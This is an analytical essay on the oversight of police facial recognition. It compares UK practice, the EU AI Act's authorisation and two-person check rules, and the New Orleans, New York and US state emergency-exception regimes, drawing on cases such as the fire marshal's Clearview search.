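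In May 2026 the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, at an anti-immigration march, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The Met said it had intelligence about a possible threat to public safety from someone attending. Big Brother Watch replied that people should not have to pass a biometric identity check to speak freely. Under the policy, the authorising officer had to consider whether the cameras would deter people from marching. Even a superintendent who weighs this honestly belongs to the organisation responsible for keeping order at the march.

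Separating the authorising officer from the commander protects the public against one overenthusiastic officer, but much less so if the whole force wants more deployments. An outside authority could approve planned deployments without much delay, since the police already prepare the paperwork in advance. Emergencies are harder, but an inspector could still authorise a deployment first if someone outside the force had to review the decision by a fixed deadline.

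### The proposed law

The government consulted on a legal framework between December 2025 and February 2026. The Home Office announced new laws and an independent watchdog in November, but Parliament has not yet passed the laws.

*Facial Recognition Security* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports the government's position that live cameras should look only for wanted criminals. Taken literally, this would be narrower than the present rules. The Met may search for missing people, vulnerable people and victims of serious crime, and the College also allows watchlists to include some witnesses and close associates of suspects. CaraComp notes that such a limit would apply to the watchlist, and the cameras would still scan everyone who walked past.

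If the watchdog can only inspect deployments afterwards, a superintendent, or an inspector in an emergency, will still approve them. To address the complaint that police authorise themselves, the watchdog would need the power to refuse permission or to end an urgent deployment.

The law will also have to deal with a method outside the College's guidance on live facial recognition, in which an officer photographs someone and immediately searches for the face. The Met has announced a six-month trial of this method for a small number of trained frontline and custody staff. It also plans to install fixed live facial recognition cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

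## The EU AI Act: two-person checks and authorisation after the fact

The Metropolitan Police authorises its own use of live facial recognition. In the European Union, police generally need permission from a judge or an independent authority for such use under the AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems. The Act also requires two people to confirm a face match before police act on it, and specifies who must approve retrospective searches. All of these rules have exceptions, and only those on live use apply so far.

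The Act calls both kinds of face search "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. Checking a traveller's face against their own passport does not count. The company that supplies a system is its "provider", and the police force that uses it is the "deployer". Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from EU policing law, so the limits on police face searches in Articles 5 and 26 largely do not bind them.

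### Which rules apply today

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website, gives these dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on live use in public, with exceptions (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on untargeted scraping of faces (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
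| Two-person check (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| Authorisation of retrospective searches, and other duties of police forces (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |

The last two rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, along with the rest of the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, which include face searches. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up supervisory arrangements.

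Some police forces will have even longer to comply. If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before December 2027, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A force that buys face search software in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could run searches without either safeguard until August 2030, unless national law requires them.

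### The two-person check

The current wording of the rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, bars police from taking any "action or decision" based on the software's identification unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. This seems to cover visiting a candidate's home or putting their picture in a photo lineup, as well as arresting them.

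The requirement to check a match "separately" is weaker than it sounds. According to recital 73, part of the Act's preamble, the two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the operator of the system, and it can be enough for the system's log to record each check. The second person may know the first one's answer, although the experiments with labelled pairs found that this sways people. Two officers who look at the same screen one after the other and each click "confirm" would probably satisfy the rule. The three people who approved the match to Porcha Woodruff would probably satisfy it too, if they had the necessary training.

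Article 14 also requires providers to design their systems so that reviewers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard a result. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to test how well reviewers compare faces.

The two-person rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where EU or national legislators have decided in law that it would be disproportionate. The officer on duty can't make that decision. But Article 14 doesn't limit the exemption to emergencies or require another safeguard in place of the second person. It also doesn't require countries to tell the Commission when they use the exemption, so such laws may be hard to trace. No force has needed the exemption yet, because the two-person rule doesn't apply until December 2027.

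There is a reasonable case for an exemption in live use, where the person may walk away before a second trained officer has checked the match. An exemption is much harder to justify for a retrospective search, where a second check might take an hour. A country could limit its exemption to live alerts.

Software companies might also try to avoid the high-risk rules altogether. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or a "preparatory task" for a human assessment, and the provider makes that judgement itself. A provider could argue that its software is only preparatory because police treat every match as an investigative lead. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) mostly rule out this argument. Under the draft, software goes beyond a narrow procedural task if it scores or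 ranks its input data, and beyond a preparatory task if it produces a specific recommendation. A candidate list ranked by similarity score fits the first description and arguably the second. However, the Act's preamble gives "searching" as an example of preparatory work, so a provider would still have some basis for claiming the exemption.

### Live use in public places

Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

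- Finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or finding missing people.
- Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- Locating or identifying someone suspected or convicted of a crime on a list of sixteen kinds, including murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery and drug trafficking. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

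Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, police may not, for example, use live facial recognition to identify a shoplifter or scan a festival crowd in the hope of finding people with outstanding warrants. They may scan the crowd for one man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will come. The guidelines date from February 2025 and are not binding, as *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), points out. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But on the Commission's reading, many of the Met's deployments at crime hotspots would be unlawful in the EU.

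The police may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", though the guidelines also allow a search for several people linked to the same terrorist threat. This limit protects privacy and also reduces errors. At a false match rate of one in a million, 40,000 passers-by would set off about 400 false alerts if the watchlist held 10,000 people, but 0.08 on average if it held two.

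The ban also covers searches with a short delay, since otherwise police could avoid it by waiting a minute. The Commission considers a search retrospective at least when the person has probably left the place where the image was taken. An officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and searches for the face at once may therefore be breaking the ban.

Before a live search, the force must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers who the system will affect, how it could harm them and how people will oversee it. The force must also register the system in an EU database. It then needs authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.

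Police may start using the system before they have authorisation in a "duly justified situation of urgency", according to the copy of Article 5 published by the compliance firm Prighter. They must then request authorisation without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that this route is for cases where it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get authorisation beforehand.

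In an emergency, police may also register the system afterwards, but Article 5 still requires them to prepare the impact assessment first. A force without one when a child disappears cannot lawfully use the system to search. Police have 24 hours to request authorisation, but Article 5 sets no deadline for the decision, so a short search may be over before a judge has read the request.

Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. Each country decides how far such fines apply to its public authorities.

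### Retrospective searches

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out a looser system for retrospective searches. When police make a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of any crime, including shoplifting, they must request authorisation beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. The 48 hours presumably start with the search, though the text doesn't specify this. A judge can authorise the search, as can an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. Unlike Article 5, Article 26 doesn't require that authority to be independent. If the request is refused, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

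Police do not need authorisation for "the initial identification of a potential suspect", as long as they work from facts that are objective, can be checked and have a direct connection to the crime. This exception covers the most familiar kind of police face search, in which officers have a picture of an unknown thief and want a name. The searches that led to the arrests of Woodruff, Robert Dillon and Alvi Choudhury were all attempts to name an unknown person. If they had taken place in the EU with Article 26 in force, the police would probably not have needed permission from anyone outside the force.

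The rule mainly affects searches for someone police have already identified, such as searching a week's recordings from a railway station for a named suspect. There is good reason to require permission, because such a search intrudes on everyone who used the station. But its typical error is to place the suspect somewhere they never were, whereas a mistaken first identification can bring someone unconnected to the case under suspicion.

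The exception does have a practical justification. British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on their national database, and a judge who had to approve each one would have little time to consider any of them. The judge would also have to approve the search before anyone had seen the candidate matches, so they could not catch a wrong one.

Some limits apply even to a first identification. Each search must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific crime. The police may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. They must record each search in the case file and report their use of retrospective searches to the authorities every year.

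Article 26's most important limit is that police may not take a decision with an "adverse legal effect" on someone based solely on the software's output. It doesn't specify what else they need. The case against Woodruff consisted of a match and a photo lineup, so it did not rest solely on the output. Article 26 might therefore allow an arrest on that evidence, though Detroit's present rules would prohibit it.

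It's also unclear whether the two reviewers' confirmation counts as more than the system's output. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the equivalent rule for live use as a ban on arrests "without further checks", and connects it to the two-person check. If two people agreeing that the faces match counts as a sufficient further check, police could still arrest someone with no other evidence.

### A kidnapping, hour by hour

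Suppose a man abducts a six-year-old girl at 18:00 on a Saturday in 2028, and a security camera records his face. The country's law allows live searches for abducted children and kidnapping suspects, and has kept the two-person check. The police have already completed the impact assessment, registered their system and brought it into line with the Act.

| Time | What happens | What the Act requires |
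|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 18:30 | Police search custody photographs with the picture of the man | Nothing from a judge, because this is a first identification |
| 19:00 | Two examiners separately confirm one candidate, a man called Weber | Police may now act on the match, but may not arrest Weber on the software's output alone |
| 19:30 | Officers find the van empty beside the central station. The duty judge cannot be reached | Police may use the urgent route |
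| 19:40 | Police start live searches for Weber and the girl at four stations, to run until midnight | A request for authorisation by 19:40 on Sunday at the latest |
| 19:50 | Police search the central station's recordings for Weber | A request by 19:50 on Monday at the latest, because Weber is now a known suspect |
| 20:15 | The judge calls back and police make both requests | Police may not wait for the deadlines, because they must ask "without undue delay" |
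| 20:40 | The recordings show Weber and the girl boarding a train | Two people must confirm the match before police act on it |
| 21:10 | A camera at the last stop produces an alert. Two officers compare the pictures and stop the man. The girl is with him and gives her name | The officers now have evidence besides the match |
| 21:20 | Police switch off the cameras at all four stations | The search is no longer necessary |
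| 22:00 | The judge decides on both requests | If the judge refuses, police must delete the data from both searches |

If the duty judge had answered at 19:30, the police would have had to request authorisation before starting the live search. They could have searched the recordings for the girl without authorisation, because the 48-hour rule covers only searches for people suspected or convicted of a crime.

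If the judge refused authorisation at 22:00, the police would lose the live alert and the match from the recordings, but the girl could still describe what happened and the officers how they found her. National law largely determines whether a court would accept evidence that police obtained through a search the judge later refused to authorise.

Suppose Weber is innocent and just looks like the kidnapper. By the time the judge hears of him, two examiners have confirmed the match and the request describes him as the suspect. The judge can ask what else connects him to the crime, but the authorisation rules don't require the judge to compare the faces. The mistake wouldn't affect the search for the girl, because her parents supplied her photograph and nobody had to guess who she was. In an emergency like this, it is safer to search for the victim than for a suspect the software has just picked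 out.

### Probe images and logs

Article 26 requires a police force to ensure that the input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. A probe image is presumably input data, and it would be hard to argue that a photograph of Woody Harrelson was relevant to finding a beer thief in New York. But Article 26 sets no minimum resolution, no limit on how much of the face may be covered and no rule on editing.

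The provider could set an image quality standard instead, because police must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions require 64 pixels between the eyes, the force must comply, but if they only warn that poor images are less reliable, the user still decides whether an image is good enough.

The rules on logs are more specific. Article 12 requires a face search system's log to record when each use took place, which reference database it searched, the probe image if there was a match, and who verified the result. In Dillon's case, such a log would have shown which system the Jacksonville sergeant used. But police need to keep logs for only six months unless other law sets a different period, and officers arrested Dillon more than eight months after the search. By then, a defence lawyer might have to rely on whatever the police had written in the case file.

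Police forces must also monitor their systems for problems, suspend use if a system may present a risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. A wrongful arrest could count as a serious incident, since the Act's definition includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. But police do not have to report sensitive operational data, so their reports could omit much of what an outsider would need to understand the mistake.

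### Scraped faces and police databases

Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban, which eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* also covers, is aimed at companies like Clearview AI. Police who only search a database that someone else has scraped may not break it, but they could still break data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Dutch data protection authority has rejected fighting crime as a legal basis for a private company's use of biometric data.

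The Act contains little on the photographs that police take themselves. Article 2(7), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves existing data protection law in place, including the EU's 2016 directive on police data. Under that directive, police may process biometric data only where strictly necessary, must keep personal data accurate and must set time limits for deleting or reviewing it. The directive and national law therefore determine how long a force can keep the photograph of someone it never charged.

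The two-person check cannot replace those rules, because it would not catch a mistake in the records like the one that led to Guillermo Ibarrola's arrest.

### National laws on live use

Under Article 5, police may use live facial recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it. The law must specify which of the permitted purposes and crimes it covers and name the authority that will decide on requests. The country must notify the Commission of the law within 30 days of adopting it, and may set stricter limits than the Act does.

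The German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and its police began live searches around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. They may look for missing people, victims of abduction or trafficking and people who pose a terrorist threat, normally with a judge's order. These are only some of the purposes that Article 5 permits.

In March 2025 Hungary banned marches such as Budapest Pride and extended police face searches to minor offences, which include attending a banned march. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act. Attending a march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so a live search for marchers would be illegal. But the Hungarian system compares still pictures, and its legality depends partly on how quickly police can run the search. Under the Commission's test, a search that returns names while the marchers are still in the street would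 probably count as live.

### Objections from both sides

Some critics consider the conditions for live use unworkable. The Future of Privacy Forum lists several obstacles. A country must first pass a detailed law. The police must then complete an impact assessment, for which the Commission had not yet published a template, and then persuade a judge or other authority that the particular search is necessary and proportionate. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reports that business groups complained of heavy compliance burdens when the Act passed.

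The Forum itself replies that the limits are "a feature, not a bug", since lawmakers wanted live use to be rare. Police can also do most of the work in advance, as in the kidnapping example, and the urgent route covers cases where they can't reach a judge. The conditions therefore hinder police less in emergencies than the list of steps suggests.

The stronger complaint is that Article 5 would restrict ordinary policing. Many of the Met's arrests with live cameras probably came from deployments that it would forbid. People who were wanted for burglary or had breached a court order would have walked past. The EU has accepted that loss so that police do not routinely scan millions of people who are not wanted for anything. Whether this is a good trade depends on how serious the crimes were and how many of the wanted people the police would have caught anyway.

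Other critics think the exceptions are too wide. The European Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance in June 2023 but accepted exceptions in negotiations that December. One argument for the full ban is that a city can't find a kidnapped child within the hour unless the cameras and software are already in place, and once they are, only the law prevents wider use. Supporters of the exceptions can answer that Article 5 limits the purposes and requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each search. That may not reassure everyone, because Buenos Aires requested far more biometric data than it needed to find fugitives.

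The list of crimes also gives countries some discretion. The Forum points out that the Act relies on national definitions of crimes, so police in one country may be able to use live facial recognition for conduct that would not qualify in another. The requirement that a crime carry a maximum sentence of at least four years has the same effect, and a parliament could bring more cases within the rule by raising a maximum sentence.

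For people whom police might arrest by mistake, the exceptions for retrospective searches matter more. Most of the wrongful arrests described so far began with an attempt to identify someone in a recorded image. For those searches, the Act requires no authorisation, and countries may drop the two-person check. Article 26 allows national parliaments to pass stricter laws on retrospective searches, so they could adopt a rule like Detroit's on independent evidence without waiting for December 2027.

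## New Orleans and New York: who may approve an exception

The EU's rules on urgent searches are written for police who run the search themselves and ask someone for permission. In New Orleans, officers received face matches from a private camera network, and in New York they received one from a fire marshal. Both cities already had rules on which searches the police could make, but getting matches from outside the department bypassed them.

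### The New Orleans ordinance

The New Orleans City Council banned police use of facial recognition in 2020. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, the vote came a month after the news site reported that police had been using the software despite years of denials.

Violent crime then rose, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell and police leaders pressed the council to lift the ban. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to allow searches in investigations of 39 violent crimes, including murder, rape and stalking. Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022) reported on 1 August that police would need a judge's approval, but three days later the council passed a second ordinance without that requirement.

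The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* explains why the New Orleans council dropped judicial approval from the ordinance. The original text required a judge or magistrate commissioner to approve each request, and the officer to swear that every other way of identifying the person had failed. The criminal court judges objected, and their administrator told the council that nobody had shown them how the technology worked or what limits would apply. The council removed the approval requirement, passed the rest 6 to 0, and urged the court to "accept a role in receiving information" about police searches. One resident asked why the council had allowed the technology at all if the judges didn't understand it.

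The remaining safeguards were the list of crimes, the route for requests and the reports. The police had no face search software, so they sent requests to the Louisiana Fusion Center, which several law enforcement agencies share at the State Police headquarters. Every quarter the police had to tell the chair of the council's Criminal Justice Committee how many requests they had made, who the suspects were and whether an arrest followed. The council could see a pattern of misuse only in the searches that the police reported.

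### Alerts from Project NOLA

Project NOLA is a nonprofit camera network founded by Bryan Lagarde, a former police detective. It places cameras on businesses and homes, and more than 200 of them can run facial recognition, according to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The software compared passers-by with a watchlist and alerted officers when it found a match.

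In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that New Orleans police had been receiving these alerts for two years. The 2022 ordinance allowed only searches of still images after a crime, made through the Fusion Center, as Biometric Update summarises it. The difference between the two routes was large:

| | Request under the 2022 ordinance | Project NOLA alert |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A picture from the investigation of a listed violent crime | Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist walks past a camera |
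| Who runs the search | The state Fusion Center | A private organisation |
| Decision beforehand | Police decide to make a request in a particular case | None for the individual alert |
| Where the result goes | To the police who made the request | To officers' phones |
| Report to the council | Quarterly | None |

The alerts went out without a request, so nobody decided that a particular crime justified a search. They also bypassed the Fusion Center, the only body outside the city's police that handled every lawful search. The council had already removed the requirement for a judge's approval, so lawful searches did not need it either.

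The council received no record of the alerts because its quarterly reports covered requests, and an alert did not require a request. Project NOLA had no contract with the police department. The ACLU says that individual officers dealt with Project NOLA on their personal phones, or through calls, texts and emails with its staff. The department had no system for logging evidence from face matches, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. Even an official who wanted to include the alerts in the quarterly report would therefore have had no log to consult.

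Lagarde says he was open about facial recognition from the start. The council probably knew the network well, since The Lens had described it in 2022 as a police partner with 4,000 cameras, but it may not have known how often the cameras led to a stop or an arrest. Lagarde also told Michigan Public (2025) that Project NOLA passes on information, such as how often someone sells drugs, what kind and who is armed, once it reaches a certain level. This leaves a private organisation to judge who deserves police attention, and selling drugs is not in itself a violent crime.

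### The suspension and the draft policy

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, stopped the alerts in spring 2025 after discovering that some officers had downloaded an app that received them directly. "We weren't sure it fully squared with the city's ordinance", she told the television station WDSU, according to ALT 92.3. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said the alerts violated the ordinance, which did not allow live facial recognition from a third party.

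The suspension began in the police district that covers the French Quarter and became citywide a few weeks later, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. On 16 May ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Project NOLA used its cameras to help search for them. It is unclear who approved this or under what rule. The ordinance's process did not provide for live searches, even urgent ones, though many people would support using the cameras to find escaped prisoners.

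The council then considered Ordinance 35,137, written by a police legal official, which would have legalised live searches for wanted people, missing people and suspects in violent crimes. After several postponements, Councilmember Oliver Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew it in August 2025. His campaign said the ordinance needed "further study on impacts" and that a new state law on immigration enforcement raised legal questions, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). No replacement appears to have passed.

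The police have also drafted a revision of their own policy, the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*. The draft is undated, but several of its rules would close gaps that Project NOLA exposed:

- A lieutenant or someone more senior must approve each use in writing, and an email is enough.
- An outside organisation may provide face searches only under a written agreement.
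- Officers must log every request and use, including any that goes through an outside organisation. The log names the officer and the approving supervisor, and records the crime, the suspect's race, age and gender, and whether a match or an arrest followed.

The draft also copies Detroit's ban on arrests based only on a match and a lineup identification.

The draft's emergency rules are looser. Police may search for a missing person without a lieutenant's approval if they reasonably believe the person is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must still log the search, but nobody has to decide afterwards whether the danger was real. Officers also need not certify that other ways of identifying someone have failed if there are "exigent circumstances", a term the draft does not define.

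The draft's sentence on who must approve each use is also unfinished, breaking off after the words "on a case-by-case basis by". Elsewhere the draft requires a lieutenant's approval, but one paragraph allows approval by the officer's immediate supervisor "and/or" a lieutenant, so an officer in a hurry would presumably seek only the supervisor's approval.

The council has tightened its oversight of other police technology since then. In August 2026 it voted unanimously for quarterly reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). These reports will be public, so people outside the council can at least notice if something is missing. In September the city turned down money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*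 (2026).

### New York's policy of February 2026

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) revised its *Facial Recognition: Impact and Use Policy* on 4 February 2026 to comply with a change in the city's surveillance technology law. The reference database, which the NYPD calls its photo repository, may contain only arrest and parole photographs of people charged with a crime. It leaves out photographs from arrests whose records the courts have sealed. The department says it doesn't use live facial recognition.

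A search goes through several people:

1. The detective on the case submits the probe image with a case number.
2. A trained facial recognition investigator checks that the purpose is a permitted one, picks the best image and runs the search. If the images are too poor, the detective may send others.
3. The same investigator compares the candidates with the probe image, looking at features such as ears, scars and tattoos.
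4. The detective does a background check on the possible match.
5. Other facial recognition investigators review the match.
6. A supervisor gives final approval, and the detective receives a report with a warning that the match does not justify an arrest.

This resembles the process in Detroit that approved the match to Porcha Woodruff, with a background check added. As in Detroit, the colleagues who review the match know that someone has already chosen it. But the policy forbids the kind of edited probe images that the department once used, and allows only cropping, rotation and changes in brightness.

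An investigator may not compare a probe image with photographs outside the repository unless "the Chief of Department, Chief of Detectives, and Deputy Commissioner of Intelligence and Counterterrorism" approve it for a specific case. The previous version of the policy required approval from only the Chief of Detectives or the Deputy Commissioner. Read literally, the new wording requires all three to approve, which makes it one of the strictest internal rules on exceptions in any of these cities. But all three work for the police, and the rule doesn't require them to record their reasons or tell anyone outside the department. They also decide whether the department may use facial recognition in ways the policy didn't foresee.

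The policy has no separate procedure for emergencies. Police may search "to mitigate an imminent threat to health or public safety", such as an active terrorist plot, but this is one of six permitted purposes, and the usual reviews still apply. If detectives have a picture of a man planting a bomb and he has never been arrested in New York, his photograph won't be in the repository, so they need the three commanders to allow a wider search. The commanders could agree by phone in a few minutes, but the policy names no deputy to act for one who can't be reached.

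The NYPD also does not seek court approval. Its policy justifies this on the grounds that the software only analyses images the NYPD has obtained lawfully. That argument is stronger for a search of arrest photographs than for a search of billions of pictures from the internet, because the police did not obtain the internet pictures.

### The fire marshal's search

A criminal case that ended in June 2025 shows how the earlier version of this policy worked in practice. Police accused Zuhdi Ahmed, a pro-Palestinian protester, of throwing an object at a student at Columbia University in April 2024. Judge Valentina Morales of the city's Criminal Court described the facial recognition search in *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A*, published on FindLaw.

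The NYPD's own face search failed to identify the suspect, so the department posted his picture on Instagram. On 3 June, more than six weeks after the incident, a fire marshal emailed a detective, "I ran it through our facial and it came back to this guy". New York's fire marshals have police powers, and the fire department had access to Clearview AI, whose database of pictures scraped from the internet is far larger than the NYPD's repository. The search had found photographs of a young man at a high school graduation in 2022.

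The detective watched a video of the graduation. The marshal sent links to more pictures, including one from a school prom, and offered to get a driving licence photograph once the detective had a name. The detective sent him Ahmed's name and licence number about two hours after the first email. The marshal replied "Bingo" four minutes later.

He then gave the detective Ahmed's licence photograph, which the NYPD could not have obtained without a court's permission. Someone at the NYPD digitally changed the length of Ahmed's neck in the picture and put it in a photo lineup, where the student picked him. Prosecutors could not properly explain the change. Their only evidence connecting Ahmed to the incident was the match and the lineup, as in the case against Woodruff. Unlike in her case, nobody has established that the match was wrong.

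Morales found that the search clearly broke NYPD policy. Nobody suggested that the Chief of Detectives or the Deputy Commissioner had approved it. Prosecutors said the marshal acted on his own after seeing a picture of the suspect, but they gave conflicting accounts of where he saw it. Morales noted that the emails did not show who made the first phone call, and that they even suggested police had asked for help.

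Morales dismissed the case because prosecutors had failed to disclose evidence properly and had run out of time, not because of the breach of policy. The law gave them 183 days to be ready for trial, and she counted 187. The prosecutors learned of the fire department's role only after the defence lawyer prompted them to ask the detective, who had had the emails all along. The fire department took nearly five months to answer a subpoena that the judge had signed, and then sent seven pages. These showed 24 possible matches, with no explanation of how the marshal had narrowed down the hundreds of results visible in his screenshots.

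There may be other cases. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represented Ahmed, alleged that a detective in a separate investigation filed a possible match hours after the NYPD's facial recognition section reported none. Internal records showed that the match came from a different police unit. Amsterdam News (2025) reported that the society asked the city's Department of Investigation to look into the NYPD's use of the technology. The society also sued the fire department for its records.

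### Whether the new policy would have stopped it

Under the 2026 policy, a detective who wanted a Clearview search in Ahmed's case would have needed three commanders to agree. They might well have refused, because the incident was six weeks old and nobody was in immediate danger. But a detective who receives a match by email may not think of it as a search that needs approval. The policy covers requests from other agencies for the NYPD to run a search, but it has no specific instruction for a detective who is offered a result by another agency.

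Massachusetts law deals with this more directly. Police there may accept evidence from someone else's facial recognition system only if no public agency or official knowingly asked for the search, or helped to obtain it, in breach of the state's rules. A fire marshal is a public official, so the rule would apply whether the marshal or the police made the first contact. The rule is weaker against a private network that volunteers its alerts, although officers who install an app to receive them have arguably asked for them.

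The new policy also might not have prevented the lineup. Its ban on altering faces applies to probe images, not to lineup photographs. It requires "corroborating evidence" before an arrest, but unlike Detroit's rules, it doesn't bar police from using a lineup identification as the only corroboration.

### Emergency exceptions in state law

Washington and Massachusetts both require a court's permission for some uses of facial recognition, except in an emergency, but the uses differ. Washington's law, chapter 43.386 of the state's code, requires a warrant for live identification and for tracking someone's movements. A court can also issue an order, on easier terms than a warrant, to find a missing person or identify someone who has died. Washington requires neither for a single search with a picture from a shop camera, but Massachusetts does regulate such searches. The Massachusetts Legislature's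 *Section 220* requires police to get a court order to compare a picture of an unknown person with photographs of known people, unless there is an emergency or the unknown person is dead.

A Massachusetts bill, the House of Representatives' *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), would tighten the emergency rule. A House committee recommended it in October 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. The table includes the bill as written.

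| | Trigger | Approver | Deadline for telling a court | Consequence if the claim was unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | "Exigent circumstances", with no definition | Nobody named | None | None stated |
| Massachusetts, current law | Reasonable belief in an emergency with a "substantial risk of harm" to someone, which requires a search without delay | The police agency, with no rank named | None | None stated |
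| Massachusetts, 2025 bill | Reasonable belief in an emergency with "immediate danger of death or serious physical injury", which requires a search without delay | The police, with no rank named for prior approval. A supervisor signs a sworn statement afterwards | 48 hours after police get the results | Courts may not admit information from an unlawful search |

American courts use "exigent circumstances" for situations where police have no time to get a warrant. These usually include danger to life, but can also include a suspect about to escape or evidence about to disappear. Washington police could therefore claim an emergency when nobody is in danger. The trigger in Massachusetts is narrower in that someone must be at risk of harm, but the harm doesn't have to be physical or immediate.

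Neither state specifies a rank, so a junior officer could make the decision unless the force's own rules prevent it. British guidance requires at least an inspector. Massachusetts requires the officer to write down the facts behind the emergency and send the request to the state police, the motor vehicle registry or the FBI. Someone outside the officer's force will therefore usually see the request, though the law doesn't require that person to question it.

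Neither state sets a specific penalty for police who exaggerate an emergency. A defendant might still persuade a judge to exclude the evidence on constitutional grounds, and Washington helps by requiring police to disclose before trial that they used facial recognition on the defendant. But someone whom police stop and release has no trial, and so might never learn that police used it.

The Massachusetts bill would give defendants much more, including the other possible matches and why police chose the match they did. Its 48-hour rule is weaker than the similar deadlines in the EU's AI Act, because police would only have to file a statement, which the court would not have to approve or reject. If the search never led to a prosecution, the statement might go unread.

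The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #180 to H4860* already included a 48-hour filing in 2020. That year the legislature passed stricter rules than the present ones, but Governor Charlie Baker objected that they ignored the technology's "important role" in solving crime, according to GPB. He eventually signed what the ACLU of Massachusetts calls much weaker language.

### How often police use the exceptions

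This question is hard to answer in Washington. Judges there must report each year on the warrants they grant or refuse for live identification and tracking, but emergency uses have no warrant, so they don't appear in these reports. New York's policy doesn't require the NYPD to publish the number of searches outside its repository, and New Orleans has no count of the Project NOLA alerts.

Massachusetts does publish figures. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2023) lists 14 requests to the state police from September 2022 to the end of September 2023, four of them emergencies. The office's 2024 report lists 45 over the following period and attributes seven to "exigent circumstances". Two searches from September 2023 appear in both reports, so the total is 57. Police made 12 of these without a court order, for these reasons:

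| Reason given | Searches |
|---|---|
| Identifying a dead person | 8 |
| Fraud or a fraudulent licence | 2 |
| An unresponsive jogger | 1 |
| A missing or endangered child, in a sex trafficking case | 1 |

Only two of the 57 searches, or 3.5%, seem to have involved a living person in danger. The official figures make emergencies look much more common because they include searches to identify the dead, which the law allows without an order even when there is no hurry.

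The two fraud cases are harder to explain. In June 2023 police in Norwood made an emergency request listed in the report as "Identity fraud, larceny by check". Perhaps someone was at risk in a way the description doesn't show. The officer should have recorded the reason for the urgency, but the published table does not include it. The other case, involving a fraudulent licence, may have come under an exemption for state police work on identity documents.

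Two apparently genuine emergencies in about two years do not suggest widespread abuse. But the reports include only requests made through official channels. If a Massachusetts detective had received a match from a friend with Clearview access, as the New York detective did, the table would probably omit it.

### The case for speed and the case for outside review

Police have good reasons to want a quick decision. According to Biometric Update, Project NOLA's cameras located escaped prisoners within minutes during the New Orleans manhunt. Police could have lost that chance if a judge had taken an hour to read an application. Kirkpatrick wants the city to run its own live system, with limits on its use and without Project NOLA. Washington's legislature was wary enough of facial recognition to require warrants, but it also wrote that the technology can help find missing people and the subjects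 of Amber alerts (public appeals about abducted children).

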